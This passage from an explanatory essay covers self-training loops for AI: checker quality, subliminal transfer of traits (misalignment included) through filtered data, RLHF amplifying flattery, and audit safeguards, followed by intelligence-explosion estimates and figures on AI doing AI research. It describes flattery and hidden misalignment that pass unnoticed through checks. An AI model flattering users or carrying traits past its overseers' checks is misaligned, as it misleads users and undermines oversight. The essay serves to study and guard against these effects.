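| Start | 90 | 90 | 90 |
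| After round 1 | 95 | 97 | 102.5 |
| After round 2 | 97.5 | 100.5 | 108.8 |
| After round 3 | 98.8 | 102.3 | 111.9 |
| Eventually | 100 | 104 | 115 |

With the slightly wrong checker, the model is almost perfect after two rounds and then gets worse, although it ends up better than it started. With the badly wrong checker, the first round looks like a success, but the final model is worse than the original. In both cases the checker's rating of the model keeps rising, so the developer could only learn when to stop from an outside measurement. Making the checker stricter changes how fast the model reaches its final state, but not what that state is.

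Yi and colleagues tested this on a generator of handwritten digits that started with only 500 real images. Another model, the checker, scored the generator's new images for realism, and they kept the best 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on 60,000 real ones. Without filtering, the digits deteriorated badly. But the best checker had trained on all 60,000 images, so the filtering passed on what it had learned from real data. With weaker checkers, improvement stopped early or reversed.

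They also had a small language model summarise news articles for 15 rounds, keeping the summaries that best matched human-written ones. Its scores rose and then levelled off. Unfiltered summaries brought no clear gain but didn't cause a collapse.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) assumes a checker that knows the truth exactly. If the checker is strict enough relative to the randomness in the model's answers, the original error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Some randomness helps, because when a model barely varies its answers, the checker mostly approves things the model already had right. But when training updates only some of the weights, a checker that is too strict can make the result worse, partly because it leaves few examples to train on.

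When a program does the checking, the loop moves the model towards whatever the tests accept. If the tests for a dose calculator include only adults, the loop can settle on code that is wrong for children, and more rounds won't reveal the error. Human checkers move the model towards views they share, including outdated ones. If medical guidance changes between rounds and the labelers haven't read the new version, their checks pull the model back towards the old advice. But people can learn the new guidance and bring it into the loop.

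A copy of the model can correct careless slips, but it pushes uncertain answers towards the false beliefs it shares with the model. If the newest model replaces the checker each round, the answers the checker favours change too. Yi and colleagues' theory assumes a fixed checker, so it doesn't establish where such a loop ends.

### Traits that pass through clean data

A checker can also approve every example and still miss a flaw that passes to the next model. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning in a 2025 paper. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a properly formatted number, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining numbers alone. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They reported that misalignment, a tendency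 towards harmful behaviour, could spread in a similar way.

The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. One plausible reason is that the weights behind a preference for owls also slightly affect which numbers the model generates. A student that starts from the same weights can match those numbers by shifting its weights in the same direction, which also gives it the preference. A different model would match the numbers in some other way, without acquiring the preference. Developers who use copies of a model to train the next version from the same base therefore run a higher risk of passing on unintended traits.

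In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Using 10,000 number lists per experiment, they found that preferences passed to the student only when the add-on was of intermediate size, and that the effect disappeared when training changed all the weights.

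The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Before training, a Qwen model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training, it did so up to 50.4% of the time with the same system prompt as in training, and about 13% of the time with no system prompt.

These results make subliminal learning less likely to pass on flaws in large training runs that update all the weights, but they don't rule it out. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. Nief and colleagues studied harmless preferences for things like animals, trees and bands, so their evidence on misalignment is indirect. The effect's dependence on the prompt isn't very reassuring either, since a company may well use the same system prompt in training and in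 its product.

### Do inherited traits grow?

A trait that survives one round might grow in the next. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstitious optimism and misalignment, then training each new model on its predecessor's output. "Idempotent" means that repeating the process changes nothing further.

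In most cases the traits stayed constant or faded. When models trained on generated documents, a trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Growth was easy to disrupt. In one chat experiment, a superstitious trait grew when the first training set had 24 examples but almost disappeared when the set had 26. With enough data, though, a trait could persist for at least 20 rounds. In these experiments, every new model started from the same original weights, and only the generated text carried over between rounds.

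Training on preferences was more dangerous. Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and started each round from the previous round's weights. Superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive tone grew with each round, sometimes to an extreme. This mostly stopped when each round restarted from the original weights. The experiment included no real users, who would probably tire of a mystical chatbot sooner than this setup implies.

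### How a taste for flattery reaches the next model

People may reward flattery, for example, without meaning to. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed human comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

Suppose a user asks whether his plan for a restaurant is sound. One reply praises it, and an equally well-written one points out that the rent is too high. If labelers prefer the praise 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score it 0.41 points higher, by the formula given earlier. Known-answer checks won't catch this, because neither reply contains a factual mistake.

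Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the preference. A common version penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, with a strength β. At the best balance between reward and penalty,

$$\text{new odds of praise} = \text{old odds} \times e^{0.41/\beta}$$

If labelers have a 60% preference for praise, β is 0.2, and the model starts by praising half of such plans, training raises the odds of praise from 1 to about 7.6, so the model then praises 88% of them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the general condition for flattery to increase, which is that flattering answers are over-represented among those that earn high rewards.

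Copies of this model then write examples for its successor. Neither a fact-checker nor a judge trained on the same comparisons filters out the praise. If the next model learns to imitate the examples, it also starts at 88%, and another round with the same reward model raises that to 98%. By then, the training set may contain thousands of flattering answers, with no record that a mild preference among labelers produced them. Restarting from the original weights doesn't help much if the developer begins by training on those answers.

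The paper proposes limiting training so that the model can't become more flattering than it was before. This requires a way to detect flattery. A developer could ask the model about each plan twice, once as a user who favours it and once as a user who opposes it, and count how often the model's verdict changes to match the user's view.

### Safeguards, starting with the cheapest

Keeping the original human data requires little more than storage and some extra training time. Gerstgrasser's experiments directly support this, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) proves for a simplified loop that training stays stable if the ratio of human to synthetic data is above a threshold. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps models stable. Finding that share for a particular model takes trial runs. The developer can also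 restart each round from the original weights, as STaR did, and Roe's results support doing so. But keeping the human data also keeps its faults, including any flattery in the human comparisons.

Measuring variety takes some computing but hardly any labor. Besides pass@64, the developer should track a fixed set of rare cases, such as 200 questions about uncommon drug reactions. Roe and colleagues found that perplexity can mislead, because a model that repeats itself becomes easy to predict. They also measured perplexity on short blocks of text, where repetition can't lower it. In their preference experiments, the range of possible outputs at first widened as the traits grew, so measuring variety would not have revealed the problem early on.

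The survey of self-improvement also describes a proposal to restore variety by training on text to which the model assigns a low probability. The support for it comes from simulations. Mistakes can have a low probability too, as Shumailov's strange passages show, so this text needs careful checking before it goes into the training set.

Independent checkers, whether tests, specialists or another developer's model, cost more. The best evidence for them is Yi's digit experiment, in which the checker trained on the most real images produced the largest gains. To avoid passing on subliminal traits, the developer can also have a model with a different base from the one being trained write the training examples, because checking the examples alone will not reveal these traits.

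Human audits between rounds are the most expensive safeguard, and the evidence for them is indirect. In Yi's theory, the checker can be a person, and the dose example shows why someone has to check the model's answers against the truth, not the checker's verdicts. Reading 300 random answers gives a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that occurs in 1% of answers, but only a 26% chance if it occurs in 0.1%. Auditors should therefore also read answers from rare categories chosen in advance. At the earlier price of $3.33 each, 300 generalist judgements cost about $1,000. If specialists earning $50 an hour need ten minutes per answer, 300 answers cost about $3,750, including the labeling company's share.

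The auditors should compare each new model with both its predecessor and the first model. A decline of two points a round is too small for an audit of this size to detect, but it adds up to ten points after five rounds. The auditors also need to read the model's answers to new questions, because the training data may look clean even if the model has changed. The developer can catch flattery by hiding the user's opinion from the auditors, who then judge whether the restaurant plan is sound without knowing what its owner hoped to hear.

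## What would make the loop speed up

In most of the loops that stalled or got worse, the developer kept the training method, the checker and the way of setting problems the same, and changed only the model each round. Copies of the model can also work on those other parts, for example by writing a faster training program or designing a better checker. Each round then starts with a better method as well as a better model.

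Suppose copies find a way to generate text with half the computation. The same chips can now run twice as many copies, which doubles the labour available to find the next improvement. That improvement will probably be harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy ones first. With twice as many copies, an improvement that needs three times as much work as the last one takes 50% longer, but one that needs one and a half times as much takes 25% less time. Eth and Davidson (2025) use this kind of example in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to show that research can speed up even as it gets harder.

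### The growth condition

Eth and Davidson use "software" to mean everything that goes into an AI system except the chips, such as training methods, data and the programs that run the model. Software efficiency doubles when the same chips can do twice as much useful research. The number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles is called *r*.

One doubling of efficiency then takes 1/*r* doublings of total research. If *r* is 2, the total has to grow from 100 units to 141, and then from 141 to 200. The first step takes 41 units of work and the second takes 59, or 1.41 times as many. But twice as many copies do the second step, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. In general,

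$$\frac{\text{time for the next doubling}}{\text{time for the last doubling}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

| | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time relative to the last doubling | 0.71 | 1 | 2 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 48 months |

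The loop speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, but it can still be fast for a while as it slows. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in less than a year.

The *r* = 2 column can't continue forever either, since the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into less than 21 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that those models leave out generation time, the time one round of the loop takes. If each round takes at least a month, for instance, progress per month can keep growing without ever becoming infinite.

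The formula depends on five assumptions:

1. Copies can do every part of the research, so research labour grows as fast as efficiency.
2. Extra copies help as much as extra people did in the periods that researchers used to estimate *r*.
3. Research never runs short of data or of computing power for experiments.
4. Each improvement goes into use immediately.
5. *r* stays the same as software improves.

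The last assumption must eventually fail, because there is a limit to how much a fixed set of chips can do. The second is doubtful because copies tend to produce the same ideas. If doubling the number of copies helps only as much as hiring 50% more people, each doubling at *r* = 2 takes 94% as long as the one before, instead of 71%.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by dividing growth in software efficiency by growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

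| Field | Estimate of *r* | Next doubling's time relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 0.59 |

Image recognition is the most relevant to current AI, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 18 months at 2.4, 29 months at 1.4 and more than 12 years at 0.8. The estimate also measures research effort by the number of people publishing papers, which doesn't account for how good they are or how many chips they have. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. They adjusted upwards for improvements that aren't captured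 by efficiency figures, such as new abilities, and the size of that adjustment is also a guess.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate *r* at about 1, which is on the boundary. They assume algorithms became three times as efficient each year while research effort, including computing, also tripled. But they list other estimates of algorithmic progress, from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which would put *r* between 0.4 and 2.1 if research effort still tripled.

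Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, define *r* the same way but argue that the model has problems when applied to AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing to see how much each helps. Using copies of trained models instead of people would make this cheaper.

### Work that only people can do

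If people still have to do a share *h* of the work, and copies make the rest *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

If 10% of the work can't be sped up, making the other 90% ten times faster makes the whole job 5.3 times faster, and making it a hundred times faster makes the whole job 9.2 times faster. Even if copies did their part instantly, the whole job would be at most ten times faster. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law.

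Claude already writes code faster than Anthropic's employees can review it, so review now limits how fast the work goes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Copies of Claude could review the code instead, but they would tend to miss the same bugs as the copies that wrote it.

Eth and Davidson point out that people can move to the work that copies can't do. Once AI handles 95% of the tasks, researchers can spend all their time on the remaining 5%, which then get 20 times as much human effort. This helps, but Amdahl's law still limits the overall gain to 20-fold. To go further, the developer has to hire more people for those tasks, much as developers now hire specialists, or improve the copies until they can do some of them.

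Automating the last few per cent of the work therefore raises the possible speedup far more than automating the first half. Automating 50% of the work at best doubles the pace, while reducing the human share from 2% to 1% raises the limit from 50-fold to 100-fold. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is heading towards a future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. That would require the human share of the present work to fall to 1% or less in the first case and 0.1% or less in the second.

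### Computing power for experiments

Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a public model. Extra copies of a model could propose more ideas, but they would have to wait for the same chips to test them.

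The growth condition can take this into account. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, labour's weight in research effort is also roughly a third, so doubling the labour alone multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), or 1.26. At *r* = 2, the next doubling of efficiency needs 1.41 times as much work as the last. That doubling therefore takes 1.41/1.26 = 1.12 times as long, or 12% longer, and the loop slows down. It would accelerate only if *r* were above 3.

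Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing that experiments need. If each doubling of efficiency also halves the computing for every experiment, the same chips can run twice as many, and the ratio returns to 0.71. Copies could also catch design errors before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, as when OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing.

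This reply is convincing only if small experiments show what works in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining methods improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Some improvements may therefore need ever larger training runs to be useful. If software progress would be half as fast without growth in the computing power used for training, a measured *r* of 1.6 would fall to 0.8, and each doubling would take 19% more time than the last instead of 23% less. But researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit large models because they expected more computing power every year. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for and find different methods.

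A new model may also need months of training before it can help with research, whatever the copies discover in the meantime. A developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, but that leaves less for improving the model.

Progress may also come in spurts, because copies are better at improving some parts of the recipe than others. Suppose a developer uses half its training compute to generate attempts and half to update the weights. If copies cut the compute needed for generation by a factor of ten, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Cutting it to zero would only reduce the total to 50. The loop would look impressive for a few months and then stall, unless the copies also reduced the compute needed for updates.

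In practice, the stock of chips will grow. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and the increasing returns from training and running more copies make those chips more valuable. This wider loop is slower because chips, data centres and power supply take time to build. It is also getting more expensive. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but each unit had cost more than the last.

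### Data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that once AI systems can do AI research about as well as people, a shortage of data would slow the loop but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

Forethought's argument starts from the claim that software progress doesn't require more data, because better software gets the same abilities from less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. This claim covers the amount of data but not its quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's opposing view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering and better practice material. Forethought accepts that much of the measured gain may come from better data, so its argument depends on whether data quality can keep improving.

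Until now, developers have improved data quality largely by drawing on what people already know or have made. They filter out bad web pages, pay specialists for demonstrations and build practice environments from real software. These methods bring the data closer to the level of the best human work, which Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. There is no human work above that level to collect, so copies have to create better material than any they have seen.

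Forethought gives two reasons to think trained models can generate useful training data. The first is that reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data. The second is that a model that thinks for a long time can write better demonstrations than it could write quickly, and a model can then be trained on those demonstrations. This second method, amplification followed by distillation, works only if someone can recognise the better answer, which is hard when the question is which of two research projects will succeed next year. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that generated data has filled gaps fairly well in mathematics and programming, where answers are fairly easy to check.

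Forethought argues that even if creating better data is harder, it will be harder by about the same proportion at every later step. For example, if three successive improvements that would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months each take 50% longer, they will take 18, 13.5 and 10.1 months. Each still takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

The weakest premise is that the handicap is equal at every step. If the delay instead grew from 50% to 110% and then 200%, the three steps would take 18, 18.9 and 20.3 months, so the loop would no longer speed up. The shrinking gains in repeated loops give some reason to expect the handicap to grow, though those loops kept the same recipe. However, Forethought notes that in many fields developers already buy data close to the human ceiling. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect may be small. But that data still comes from people, so this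 doesn't test what happens above the ceiling.

New techniques create another problem. Current models learned about the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people wrote about it. If copies invent a replacement, nobody will have written about it yet, so copies that do excellent research with the Transformer might do poor research with its replacement. Forethought calls the effort needed to overcome this the paradigm tax.

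To teach the next model something new, the copies would have to write a large and varied collection of texts and add it to the training data. One paper won't replace the tutorials, because models need far more examples than people do. Forethought concedes that models often learn less from generated text than from human text, and Kang and colleagues found the same thing in their experiments with generated textbooks.

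Forethought expects developers to find training methods that need fewer examples, after which new techniques would no longer set the copies back. But the loop may need these methods to keep going, and Forethought expects the loop to produce them. Transformer thinks they will probably require a new approach to AI. Forethought is unsure how much better language models have become at learning from few examples during training. It is more confident in their ability to learn from what they read while working, without changes to their weights, but this ability also has large gaps.

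The last claim in the argument is that a learning method found inside a data centre would also work outside it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same training method, AlphaZero, can master both games. The Transformer was originally for text and now handles images and sound too. These examples support the claim, but both methods became famous because they worked so widely. Many others probably worked on only one kind of problem.

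If the claim is right, a model could learn an ordinary job from recordings of people doing it. A thousand people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share their recordings because the resulting model could help their competitors. Forethought suggests exclusive deals in which the model works only for the company that supplied the data.

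Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time the loop takes. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it covers only the period after AI can match human researchers. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay that point. There is plenty of code for AI to learn from but little material showing how a good researcher chooses what to work on. Forethought also thinks that a lack of computing power for larger training runs could "very plausibly" prevent acceleration altogether.

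### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts under close direction. It doesn't work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

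Anthropic reported these figures about itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. The figures measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% took no human time and everything else stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

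OpenAI similarly reported in September that its systems regularly complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site. InfoCom's article covers a paper in which the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warn that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop leading models. They also accept that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could prevent a runaway loop.

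Agents do best when a task has a score to improve. The Next Web reports that in an Anthropic project from April 2026, nine agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two people. This result, also self-reported, is impressive, but someone had already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

Cunningham and colleagues describe mixed results in the test reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with their models. On optimisation problems, the models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours per problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Although these results are hard to put on a common scale, they fit the view that raising a score is easier to automate than finding out why something doesn't work.

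### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and colleagues tried to calculate this. They measured models' abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. When *r* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

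They then compared this 15% threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later Anthropic survey, engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), well below the threshold.

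Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and changing its inputs can reverse the result. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Gains of that size would mean only 2% to 4% per point, so the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, similarly estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

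Other changes favour acceleration. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, below the 9% estimate. That estimate is an average over 16 points, and recent gains may have been larger. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the gain was 19% per point over that stretch. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

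They also warn that the loop could speed up on only some kinds of work. Copies might rapidly get better at tasks with a clear score, including some that make models cheaper to train, without getting much better at work that is hard to check. AI research would then speed up for a time while most other work changed slowly.

### Has progress sped up?

If the loop were already accelerating strongly, models should be improving at an increasing rate. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. That is more than twice the rate for models without step-by-step reasoning, but it has not increased. Steady progress is still compatible with a growing contribution from AI, which may have made up for ideas becoming harder to find.

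Anthropic's own models may be improving faster than this. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines the company's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and finds that the size of the speedup depends on where the faster trend begins. If it begins with Claude Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. Starting with Opus 4.6 instead gives a rise from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, more than four times as fast, but this estimate relies on very few models. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration.

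In May 2026, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and that its score might be due to an unusually large training run. A later METR report on Anthropic, which Noahpinion quotes, answers part of this objection. METR was confident that the acceleration it saw in late 2025 didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI development, but the 80% figure is a guess, and the evidence relies on Anthropic's private data and the company's own version of the capabilities index.

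Even if METR is right, the loop may not sustain itself. A tool that makes researchers twice as productive can double the pace once. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each new model has to raise productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

Noahpinion also describes Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in a few years. Patel thinks both fields have many fairly easy discoveries left for anyone persistent enough to make them. The comparison is plausible for improving a program's speed but weaker for new training methods, because checking a formal proof takes little compute, while testing a training method may take thousands of chips for weeks.

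The METR report has led several forecasters to expect faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he thinks some people have overreacted to the report. In August 2025, by contrast, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing, which combines chips and better software, would triple in speed by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave a median chance of 8%.
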